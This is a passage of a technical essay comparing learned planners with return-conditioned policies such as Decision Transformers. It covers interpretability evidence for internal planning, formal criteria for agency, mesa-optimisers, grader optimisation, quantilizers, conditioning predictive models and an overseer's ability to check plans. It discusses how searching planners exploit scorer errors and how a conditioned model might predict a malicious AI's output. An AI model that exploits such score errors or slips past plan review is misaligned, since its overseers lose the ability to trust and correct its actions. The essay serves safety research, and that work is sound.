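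The network compares alternatives, but crudely. An ordinary planner would add up the predicted reward of each route and choose the one with the higher total. This network keeps the route with the stronger marks, usually the shorter one because its two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues used this quirk to make the network choose the longer of two routes. They found the same main components in four other networks trained separately, and they consider the system a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning.

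### Could these be heuristics?

Learned patterns could explain much of this evidence without planning. A chess network might have learned thousands of tactical patterns, including one that links a knight on g6 to a rook on h4. Damaging the activations on h4 would disrupt that pattern, and a probe could read the rook's move from it. The heads that follow each piece's legal moves are harder to explain this way, because they look like general-purpose parts for working out what a piece could do from a new square. Still, a large set of patterns and a short look-ahead could be hard to tell apart in a 15-layer network.

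In Sokoban, the network's individual connections are simple rules, such as "if a box moves right, it will probably move right from the next square". The network could still be planning, since ordinary route-finding programs also repeat a simple rule many times. It matters more whether the rules combine to solve problems unlike the ones in training.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues replaced the network's final layers so that it could handle boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones it trained on. It solved 221 of 486 levels within the original size, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. In simple zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however long it waited. The follow-up study found that strengthening the path-growing connections by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. The network seems to have learned a general procedure that weakens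 over long distances.

It is fair to call that procedure planning, because it assembles routes from parts and drops blocked ones, and the player's moves depend on the result. The chess network more likely combines planning with learned habits. Sandmann and colleagues place their results between the two readings, with learned look-ahead and learned habits competing to determine the move.

### Planning inside language models

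Language models are much larger, and the evidence about them is less complete. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) studied them on Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. When a model planned successfully, probes could read a few of its upcoming decisions from its middle and upper layers.

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained versions of the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 to write complete plans. They stopped each plan at a random step, added every possible next action in turn, and trained probes on the activations. The probes could separate valid actions from invalid ones and read some facts about the state, such as which block is on which, but not others. In some models, the activations separated valid from invalid actions well, but the output probabilities did not. As in the chess puzzles,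 these models had information that their outputs did not reflect.

Both results show that future actions can be read from a network, but not that changing a represented future action would change the present one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of that kind. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, its activations represented a word that could end the line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of that word, the model wrote a line with a different ending. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues point out that explanations from this work hold only for the prompt tested, whereas an analysis of a network's connections applies to any input.

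*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that tracing a model's internal circuits takes a lot of manual engineering, and proposes a way to study planning that avoids this work. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A plan in that text takes many passes through the network to produce, so it is weak evidence about whether a single pass can contain a plan.

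### What is known about Decision Transformers

Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) is the most detailed look inside a Decision Transformer. He trained a very small one, with one layer and two attention heads, on a grid where the player has to reach a goal square while obstacles move at random. Hitting a wall or an obstacle ends the run with a reward of −1. The network received only the target return and the current view.

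The network learned to match its behaviour to the target. With a target of 0.9, it usually reached the goal. With a target of 0, it usually survived without reaching the goal, and with −1 it walked into obstacles. Bloom then disabled parts of the network one at a time. Without one attention head, it hit obstacles even when the target was 0.9. Without the other, it walked into the goal from above when the target was −1, which it normally avoided.

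He could explain most of this with rules that combine the target and the object in front of the player to give an action. Part of the behaviour came from how the software numbered the objects. The table shows how much the object directly ahead pushed the network towards moving forward instead of turning right, before any attention head acted.

| Object ahead | Push towards moving forward |
|---|---|
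| Goal | 1.42 |
| Empty square | 0.27 |
| Obstacle | 0.14 |
| Wall | −3.17 |

The software encoded a goal as 8 and an obstacle as 6, so the network's first layer represented an obstacle as something like three-quarters of a goal. The attention heads then had to correct for this.

Nothing here resembles planning, but the task required little, if any. The obstacles moved unpredictably, and the network had only one layer. Bloom described the analysis as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence, and hoped to find something closer to search in harder tasks such as mazes.

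*Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) inspected the attention heads of a Decision Transformer variant that gives each part of an action its own token. Several heads focused on particular past actions, such as an attack. This shows which inputs the network used, but not whether it represented any future actions.

No published study appears to have shown internal planning in a Decision Transformer. Leela's policy network also learned by imitating chosen moves, without being trained to predict future positions, and it developed some look-ahead, so a Decision Transformer might too. But Leela's training moves came from a deep search, whereas a Decision Transformer often learns from mediocre behaviour. The Decision Transformer also scored 0 on the four medium and large AntMaze datasets, where a network that could plan a route internally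 should have had some success. This is weak evidence against planning, because a network trained to imitate might be able to work out a better route and still not take it.

Researchers could build on the Sokoban experiments to test for planning directly. They could train a deeper Decision Transformer on recorded Sokoban games and look for future box movements in its activations. They could then change the target return and see whether the represented route changes before the player moves. If it does, they could edit the route while keeping the target return fixed, and check whether the player follows the edited route.

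## How could one decide whether such a system is an agent?

Researchers disagree about what evidence would show that a system is an agent. Some ask whether a goal predicts its behaviour, others whether it runs a search internally, and others whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects. The same system can pass some of these tests and fail others. The answer can also depend on whether "the system" means the trained weights, the weights with the control loop around them, or the developer's whole training process.

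### Does a goal predict the behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described more than one way to predict a system. Under the physical stance, we work from its parts and the laws of physics. Under the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. On this view, we are justified in calling something an agent when the intentional stance helps us predict it.

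*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, without its tree search. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of that network than the mechanical one, which is a long list of weights. The intentional stance can therefore be appropriate for a system that doesn't search.

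Orseau and colleagues turn the idea into a calculation. They describe a device as a rule that maps recent inputs to actions, and an agent as a goal plus a tendency to take the best action for that goal. If both kinds of description start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = p(behaviour | agent) / [p(behaviour | agent) + p(behaviour | device)]

where each term averages over many possible goals or many possible rules. They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last action. The numbers below are negative log-likelihoods, so the lower one belongs to the better description.

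| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The gap for the straight path makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. The slow path also counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would rarely get there. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that *Agents and Devices* tested nothing larger than these grids.

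MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a probability. For a proposed goal, they imagine players at every level of skill, each of them as random as that level of skill allows. They find the player that best predicts the system's choices, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

score = average log-probability under the best-fitting player − average log-probability under random choice

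In their example, a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting player does the same, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

At the maze junction, this score ranks a policy that usually takes the worse turn above one that slightly favors the better turn. Suppose the turn is a single decision, with a 50% chance of reaching the charger after a right turn and 10% after a left turn. A rule that always turns right scores 0.69. The conditioned policy, which turns right 56% of the time, scores only 0.006, and the cloned policy, which turns right 20% of the time, scores 0.19. The clone scores higher because it has a stronger preference between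 the turns, and the score ignores whether a policy prefers the better or the worse one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases.

Judging the conditioned policy by one decision is also unfair, because it can still reach the charger after a left turn if nothing in the maze is random. A score for the whole run would account for the later turns.

The result depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher measures. Any deterministic policy scores the maximum on the trivial goal of taking the actions it takes, so the goal should concern something else, such as where the robot ends up. For a system that follows instructions, MacDermott and colleagues say the researcher must include the instruction too. This matters for a Decision Transformer, whose instruction is a target return. In Joseph Bloom's grid, a target return of 0 usually made the network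 survive without reaching the goal square. A researcher who checked only whether the network reached that square would miss the pattern that appears when the achieved return is compared with the requested one.

This test also requires access to the environment, because a fixed log is not enough to show how other policies would do there.

### Is there a search inside?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal process rather than its behaviour. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimises an image classifier,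 but the classifier usually does no optimising itself.

They define an optimiser, which may not be quite the same as an agent. They assume that search tends to produce coherent goals, but say it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such goals.

The philosopher Ned Block argued that to judge whether a system is intelligent, we need to know how it produces its behavior. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table written in advance. Its replies would seem intelligent, but all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the table.

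A lookup table could also, in principle, replace a planner. With 100 bins for each of Hopper's 11 state dimensions, there are 10²² possible states. An engineer could run the planner once in each state and store the action it chose. If the planner's choice depended only on the current state, the table would choose the same actions without comparing any futures.

Behaviour alone can't prove that a system searches, because, as Block argued, a lookup table with a stored answer for every state could behave the same way. But nobody could build that table, and a network with a few million weights that performs well in new situations can't be storing a separate answer for every state. Block's argument is therefore a much better guide to what is logically possible than to what a particular network is doing.

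In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski objects that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser is too narrow, because it covers selection but not control. Selection compares candidates, while control steers a single course as it unfolds. A heat-seeking missile is a controller, since it keeps turning towards heat without trying out other paths first.

A Decision Transformer is closer to a controller, since it responds to each new state without comparing alternatives. The reward-seeking Trajectory Transformer compares alternatives to select a plan, and also responds to each new state by replanning after every step.

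### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' test could mistake the rock for an agent, because it is based only on what a system actually does. That test also works poorly when there are very few possible behaviours, since naming a goal can't make an already tiny description much shorter.

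Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are

choose right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choose left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the ice got so bad that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, these two numbers would swap. A mouse that had learned about the change would then choose left, which makes it an agent.

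Further experiments can show that the mouse wants the cheese and treats its position as a means of getting it. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice. It would still respond to where the cheese was if nothing else mattered.

The change has to apply on every run so that the mouse can learn about it. Recovering from a single push is not evidence of agency under this definition, because a robot may recover using exactly the same policy as before.

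By this standard, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning, a learned policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, but the process that trained it is.

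*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that an agent must transform information and also be able to change how it does so over time. Networks with frozen weights seem unlikely to meet this requirement, but a frozen transformer still might, because its response to a state also depends on the history in its input, including its own past actions.

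### The verdicts on four systems

Nobody appears to have run these tests on the planners and policies described here, so the verdicts below are inferences from how each system works, where "system" means the weights and the control loop together. The columns use MacDermott and colleagues' score, Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, and Kenton and colleagues' causal test.

| System | Does a goal predict its behaviour? | Does it search for a high score? | Would it adapt to different effects? |
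|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer, searching by likelihood | Depends on the log: yes if an expert produced it, no if the actions were random | Yes, for the most probable sequence | No, it keeps imitating the log |
| Same weights, searching by reward | Yes, if the reward predictions are good | Yes, for a high predicted return | Only if it receives updated predictions or a new score |
| Decision Transformer | Yes, if the goal is to match the requested return | Not in its code; unknown inside the network | No, a new request does not describe a new world |
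| Guided Diffuser | Yes, if the guidance works | Yes, if improving one plan counts as search | Only partly: it can follow a new guide, but its model of movement stays the same |

The likelihood search is hard to classify. It ranks many sequences by an explicit number, so it meets the definition of an optimiser, but that number measures how typical a sequence is of the log. If the log shows an expert running, the robot runs, and an observer would naturally say that it is trying to run. The goal came from the expert, which is one reason some people describe such models as simulators of agents. If the log showed random movements, the same search would produce behaviour with no evident purpose.

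One could fix this by requiring the objective to concern outcomes in the world. The likelihood search would then fail this test, while the reward search would still pass. But this adds a requirement to Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and it means that search alone does not make something an agent.

Diffuser raises a different difficulty because it improves a single plan and never compares it with another finished plan. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible weights and improve them, and most of these algorithms follow a gradient. By that standard, Diffuser should count too, since it follows the gradient of a predicted return through possible plans. Requiring a comparison between separate candidates would exclude both Diffuser and gradient-based learning algorithms.

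The Decision Transformer's row is the least certain. Its code contains no search, but the Sokoban network learned to build routes without search in its code either, so applying the internal test requires examining the Decision Transformer's activations.

### What adapts when the world changes?

Whether the system counts as an agent under the causal criteria depends on where one draws the boundary. Suppose either that someone moves the charger in the maze, or that the floor becomes slippery, so every push has a different effect.

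| What counts as the system | The charger moves | The floor becomes slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | No adaptation | No adaptation |
| Weights and control loop | Some planners adapt if given the new goal | Usually no adaptation |
| Training on the old log | Adapts if someone relabels the rewards | No adaptation |
| Training and recording a new log | Adapts | Adapts |

Diffuser is the clearest example in the second row, because an engineer can set the charger's new position as the last state of the plan, as in the Maze2D tests with changing goals. The reward-seeking Trajectory Transformer would need more work. Its reward predictions come from its weights, so an engineer would have to replace them with a new scoring function.

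A Decision Transformer has no input for this information. If an engineer requests a return of 1, the network will head for the old charger, because that is where the runs with a return of 1 ended. But a policy conditioned on a goal's location rather than a return could head for the new charger without searching, so search isn't the whole explanation.

It is unclear whether the planner or the engineer is adapting in these cases. The causal test allows the experimenter to inform the system, since people also need to be told that a charger has moved. Typing in a new position seems like informing the system, while training a new guide for Diffuser seems closer to redesigning the thermostat. I see no sharp line between the two, but changing a goal that the system already accepts as an input is much more plausibly a way of informing it than changing its code.

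A slippery floor is harder for all these systems, because their weights contain dynamics learned on floors with normal grip. Replanning helps the robot correct its position after a slip, but the next plan is still based on normal grip. D-MPC has a separate model for predicting states, which engineers could at least update without changing the part that proposes actions.

If the training data came from many floors, a transformer might also detect a slippery one from the last few steps of the history and adjust the robot's movement usefully, without any change to the weights. This would count as a new policy if "policy" means the rule the robot follows from one position to the next, but not if it means the rule from histories to actions, which stays the same.

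Offline learning also complicates Kenton and colleagues' claim that the training process is the agent. Their claim assumes retraining in the changed environment. Retraining on a fixed log would produce much the same policy as before, because the log describes the old floor. The process would adapt only if it included whoever records new data.

### Is the boundary arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure agency without first making choices like these. They begin with a common account of agency, which requires a system to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt what it does in pursuit of them. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the full set of choices a reference frame.

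In an example they borrow, the boundary of a learning system could include its random number generator and all the layers of its network, or only the last few layers. In the Trajectory Transformer, random numbers determine which actions the search compares, so leaving the generator out would put part of the choice outside the system.

One also has to decide which goals to attribute to a system. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. Some criterion has to rule out such trivial goals, and Dennett's was whether attributing the goal is useful.

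One observer might count any change in output when the input changes as adaptation, so a robot that steers around an obstacle would be adaptive. Another might count only changes to the rule that maps inputs to outputs, so a frozen policy would never adapt. Kenton and colleagues' strict verdict on frozen weights depends on the second definition.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own method, since its results depend on which variables the researcher includes. Their example is a system with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward for each action. A detailed causal model of the system contains two agents, an actor that aims for high predictions from the critic and a critic that aims for accurate ones. A coarser model contains one agent that aims for reward. Both models are correct, but a third model that treats the critic as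 the only agent leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

This example suggests that the choice of frame is less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues say, because a frame can hide an influence that matters or include processes that are irrelevant to the question. If an engineer wants to know whether a robot will cope with a wet floor this afternoon, it doesn't help to include a training run planned for next year. Abel and colleagues say it's unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they have not yet formally defined a frame. But their main point still holds for the four systems. One can't say whether the Decision Transformer is an agent, for example, without specifying which parts and which changes one means.

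### Does a capable policy have to contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, in the narrow sense of a model that gives the probability of each next state. One therefore can't deny that such a conditioned policy is an agent on the grounds that it has no model of what its actions do.

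Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can observe the whole state.
- The rules of the world stay the same, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent takes a history and a goal as input and always gives the same action for the same input.
- A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

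Given such an agent, an observer can estimate any transition probability P from its choices alone, with

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

If a push works half the time and the agent handles 51 sub-goals perfectly, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the limit rises to 0.14. With 5,001 sub-goals, the limit for that same agent falls to 0.014. So an agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals.

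In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a certain push makes the robot slip. The agent must return to the same spot and try the push ten times, and it can choose either to aim for at most r slips or to aim for more than r. If the true chance of slipping is 0.3, the probability of at most two slips is 38%, and the probability of at most three is 65%. The best choice is therefore "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. An observer who sees an optimal agent switch between those two values can conclude that the chance of slipping is between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more tries narrow this range.

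Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so they did not satisfy the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also prove that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can act optimally by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely, so one can't infer the probabilities from its choices.

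A Decision Transformer does not meet the theorem's assumptions. The biggest obstacle is that it takes a requested return rather than a goal, so nobody can offer it the bets the theorem uses. The D4RL bodies also have continuous states, and a fallen Hopper can't get back up because the episode ends. The network's failures in AntMaze show that it isn't generally competent enough either. A transformer conditioned on goals would come closer to meeting the assumptions, but it would have to accept sequences of goals and choices between them, and perform well on both.

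An observer can still learn a little about the results of actions from a return-conditioned policy by changing the requested return. At the junction, a request for 1 gives odds of 10 to 8 in favour of turning right, while a request for 0 gives odds of 10 to 72. Dividing the first odds by the second cancels out how often the logged robot turned each way and leaves 9. This matches the log, where the odds of reaching the charger were nine times as high after a right turn (1 to 1) as after a left turn (1 to 9). The information concerns returns rather than next states, and luck or hidden causes in the log could distort it.

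*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later relaxes some of the assumptions. It extends the result to worlds that the agent can't fully observe, and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

Richens and colleagues specify that the theorem shows a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem applies to any competent planner or policy. It removes one argument against calling a very capable policy an agent, but it gives no reason to think the policy compares possible futures before acting.

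### Is only the searching system an agent?

The best argument for this claim is that the system's choice depends on what it predicts will follow. In the earlier example of the Trajectory Transformer's search, candidate Q1 won because the network predicted a return-to-go of 9. If an engineer changed only that prediction to 3, Q1's score would fall from 10 to 4, and the search would drop it. This dependence is close to Kenton and colleagues' idea that reasons move an agent. It also fits Yu's conclusion that what matters is whether a controller compares the futures that follow from specified alternative actions.

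An engineer can't do the same experiment on a Decision Transformer's code, because the model doesn't predict what each action would lead to. The consequences of past actions shaped its weights during training, but when it acts, it has only the learned tendencies that resulted. Someone who thinks of an agent as something that acts for reasons has good grounds for distinguishing it from a planner. The difference also matters in practice, because an engineer can give a planner some new goals just by changing the score.

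The first objection to using search as the test of agency is that a system can search for the most likely trajectory and still only imitate the behavior in its training data. A defender of the test can reasonably amend it to require that the search rank outcomes.

The objection from copying is harder to answer. Habi, the policy trained to copy a diffusion planner, did as well as the planner in Maze2D. If only systems that search are agents, copying removed the agency without harming performance. Defenders of this view can accept that, as Block would for the lookup table, but then they must accept that agency may make no visible difference on familiar tasks. The difference would show up mainly when the goal or the world changed, and if the world's dynamics changed, a planner with frozen weights may do no better than the copy.

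The claim also assumes that we know which systems search, but the code shows only the search that programmers wrote. The Sokoban network seems to build and compare routes without any such code, so a rule based on explicit search would deny it agency because its search happens inside the network. If search inside a network also counts, the claim is more plausible but no longer separates planners from policies.

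I think this makes the word "only" too strong. A reward-seeking planner's choice depends on predicted consequences that an engineer can inspect and change, and nobody has found this property in a Decision Transformer. That is a good reason to call the planner an agent, but a weak reason to deny the label to every policy. The property belongs to the running program, since a program with the same Trajectory Transformer weights lacks it when the search ranks plans by probability.

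## Do planners and conditioned policies carry different risks?

Planners and conditioned policies tend to fail for different reasons. A planner carries out the plan with the best score, so it can act on an error in the score or in the predicted future. A conditioned policy repeats the actions that accompanied the requested result in the logged data, which may not be what the engineer intended. A planner also gives an overseer a prediction to check before the robot moves, although the prediction can be wrong and, in some systems, has little influence on the action. These differences don't always last, because an engineer can often turn a policy into a planner without retraining it.

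### Where the objective sits

In Diffuser, the objective is a separate function that scores plans. An engineer can test it on examples and replace it without retraining the main network. If the robot keeps scraping the walls, for instance, the engineer can lower the scores of plans that pass too close to them. A Decision Transformer has no such function. The engineer enters a target return, and the network responds to that number as it learned to from the log.

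Joseph Bloom's small Decision Transformer shows how training data can determine behavior that the target return leaves open. A target of −1 could have meant hitting a wall or an obstacle, but the network learned to hit only obstacles. Targets between −1 and 0 never occurred in the training data, so they had no learned meaning. An early version avoided the goal square, which Bloom traced to how the software numbered the objects.

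The contrast is weaker when the planner's score is also learned. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies planners that are given their goal as a picture. A network encodes the picture, and a plan's score is the distance between that encoding and the predicted encoding of the plan's final state. Zhang and Li executed the candidates from the last round of the search to see how good the top-scored one was. On their scale, 0 means the top-scored candidate was the best one, and 1 means choosing by score did no better than chance.

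With the JEPA-WM model, the result on PointMaze, a ball-in-a-maze task, was 0.61 (lower is better). It fell to 0.06 when the images the ball actually reached were scored instead of the predicted ones, so most of the error came from the predictions. On Push-T, where a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, the same change lowered the result only from 0.58 to 0.53. Perfect predictions would not have helped much there, because distance from the goal image was a poor guide to which of the final candidates would succeed.

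An engineer can replace a score like this, but must first discover that it is wrong. This flexibility also lets anyone who controls the code give a planner a goal that its developers never considered.

### Does searching harder make mistakes worse?

A search for the highest score tends to find plans that the scorer overrates, like the full-force push in the earlier example. Some alignment researchers call this grader optimisation. They argue that a better grader won't solve the problem, because a strong enough search over all possible plans will find one that the grader overrates.

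They do not object to planning in general. Someone who compares five plans for the weekend is not looking for the plan most likely to corrupt their own judgement. Critics reply that a short list is no safer in itself, because its safety depends on how the plans were chosen. The planners described here are partly protected from this problem when they draw their candidates from a model of logged behaviour.

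Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give a statistical version of the problem. Suppose N plans are equally good in reality, and their scores contain independent errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The plan with the best score then looks better than it is by about

σ · √(2 ln N)

That is 3.0σ for 100 plans and 4.3σ for 9,000. Quadrupling the larger search adds only 0.3σ, so under these assumptions, exploitation grows slowly. The grader-optimisation argument in effect replaces the bell curve with a distribution in which a few rare plans have enormous errors, so every extra candidate is another chance to hit one.

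Zhang and Li measured the effect of a larger search. Their planners use the cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences from a bell curve, keeps the few with the best scores, moves the curve towards them and repeats. The table shows JEPA-WM's results after a small and a large search. The "finalists" are the candidates in the last round.

| Task | Candidates scored | At least one finalist succeeds | Top-scored finalist succeeds | Random finalist succeeds |
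|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 320 | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze | 9,000 | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Push-T | 320 | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Push-T | 9,000 | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Wall | 320 | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
| Wall | 9,000 | 84.0% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

More search helped on all three tasks. The planner executes an average of the best finalists, which succeeded on Push-T 12.5% of the time after the small search and 67.4% after the large one. But after the large search, picking the top-scored finalist was hardly better than picking one at random, because earlier rounds had removed most of the candidates that the score could separate.

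Jia and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure to explain when more search should help. In a search failure, a working plan would have had the best score, but the planner never tried it. In a scoring failure, a bad plan scored at least as well as a known solution. To tell which had occurred, they scored the recorded solution to each task the planner failed.

On Push-T, the planner failed 20 of 64 tasks, and in 17 of those the known solution scored better than every candidate Jia and colleagues had recorded. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better, because of errors in the planner's predictions. When they scored real final images from Metaworld, a randomly chosen success had a 94% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen failure. With predicted images, the probability was 54%, barely better than chance.

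Making the search four times larger brought the real results closer to the goal only where search had caused the failures, and the improvement was clear for only one model. On Metaworld, leaving the model out worked better. For 168 new tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved action sequences recorded in similar situations. Using the model to choose among them solved at most 87 tasks, while averaging the 30 most similar sequences solved 127. Averaging is a policy here because it doesn't involve predicting what will happen.

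*IMWM* (2026) provides further evidence that planners often miss good plans. When it replaced the learned predictions with the true simulator, the planner barely improved, because its limited search still failed to find plans that worked.

On current robot tasks, failing to find a good plan is often a bigger problem than finding an overrated one. Experiments on these tasks can't settle the broader argument about grader optimisation, which concerns much stronger searches over much richer sets of plans.

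### Quantilizers

A planner can limit how much its search exploits errors by not always choosing the plan that scores best. *New paper* (2015), from the AI safety institute MIRI, summarises one such design, the quantilizer, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take, ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

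Suppose a model of logged behaviour generates plans, and one in 1,000 of them exploits a bug in the score. Such a plan gets the highest score but causes 1,000 units of damage, while the others cause none.

| Rule | Chance of picking the faulty plan | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| One random plan | 0.1% | 1 |
| Random plan from the top 10% (a 0.1-quantilizer) | 1% | 10 |
| Best of 50 random plans | 4.9% | 49 |
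| Random plan from the top 1% (a 0.01-quantilizer) | 10% | 100 |
| Best of all plans | 100% | 1,000 |

Taylor proves that the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the base distribution, and that the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. An engineer can rely on this limit without knowing which plans are dangerous.

A planner that draws 50 plans and keeps the best has a similar limit. It executes one of the 50, so its expected damage can't exceed the total expected damage of all 50. The cross-entropy method has no comparable limit, because it keeps moving its candidates towards whatever scores well.

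These limits apply to a single decision. Over three decisions in a row, a 0.1-quantilizer can make a dangerous sequence up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Taylor also shows that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The base distribution has to be fairly safe too, because if one logged plan in ten is dangerous, the top 10% could consist entirely of dangerous plans.

Cloning the best 10% of recorded runs, the baseline that matched the Decision Transformer on control tasks, is close to a quantilizer whose base distribution is the recorded runs. If nothing in the environment is random, a perfect clone has the same limit as the quantilizer, so no whole run is more than 10 times as likely as it was in the recordings. This limit can fail when many steps are random, because the clone copies the choices made in lucky runs but may not get the same random outcomes.

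### Conditioning as a safety proposal

A model of recorded behaviour can imitate a beginner or an expert without necessarily sharing the goals of either. Some researchers therefore call such models simulators. On this view, agents are among the things a model can simulate, much as people and rocks both follow the laws of physics, which have no goals. Researchers developed the idea mainly for language models, but a Decision Transformer is a small example because its target return sets how skilled an actor it imitates. This is partly why Bloom studied one.

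Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, base a safety proposal on a similar idea. They treat a large language model as a predictor of what a "camera" would record, where the camera is the process that collects text from the internet. They consider planning directly with such a predictor unsafe, because a system that picks the action predicted to show the most happy people on camera might pick one that only makes people look happy.

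Hubinger and colleagues would instead describe a situation and ask the model to predict what the cameras would show next. For example, an engineer could specify that a researcher has started a project and ask for the results a year later. The answer would be a prediction of a person's work rather than the highest-scoring result of a search. They think this is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models. They also expect prediction to be easier to instil than other goals because it is simple.

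They acknowledge dangers that could be fatal, mainly that the model might predict the output of another AI system, possibly a malicious one, without the user knowing.

Conditioning a model on an unusual outcome can also lead it to infer an unusual cause. In one example, the condition is that Evan Hubinger, who grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area, moves away. A model with detailed information about him might infer that there has been an earthquake.

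The same thing can happen with a robot. Suppose the robot reached the charger in 200 of 1,000 logged runs, and each of those runs recorded a return of 1. In two other runs, it knocked the charger's sensor, which wrongly recorded a return of 3. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 will charge the robot. If conditioned on 3, it will knock the sensor, because only those two runs have that return. If conditioned on 5, it has no examples and must extrapolate.

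Requesting an extreme return therefore favors errors in the log, much as searching favors errors in the predictions. Engineers using Decision Transformers commonly take this risk deliberately by setting the target above the highest possible return. Requesting a modest return avoids much of the risk by keeping the policy close to ordinary runs, but it gives up some performance.

### Can an overseer trust the displayed plan?

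With explicit search, a person or a program could reject a plan before the robot carries it out, for example if the prediction shows the robot hitting a shelf. A Decision Transformer outputs only an action, so an overseer would have to examine its activations to learn more.

However, the predicted future may be wrong. In one of Jia and colleagues' tests, the prediction showed an open door, but the real door stayed half open.

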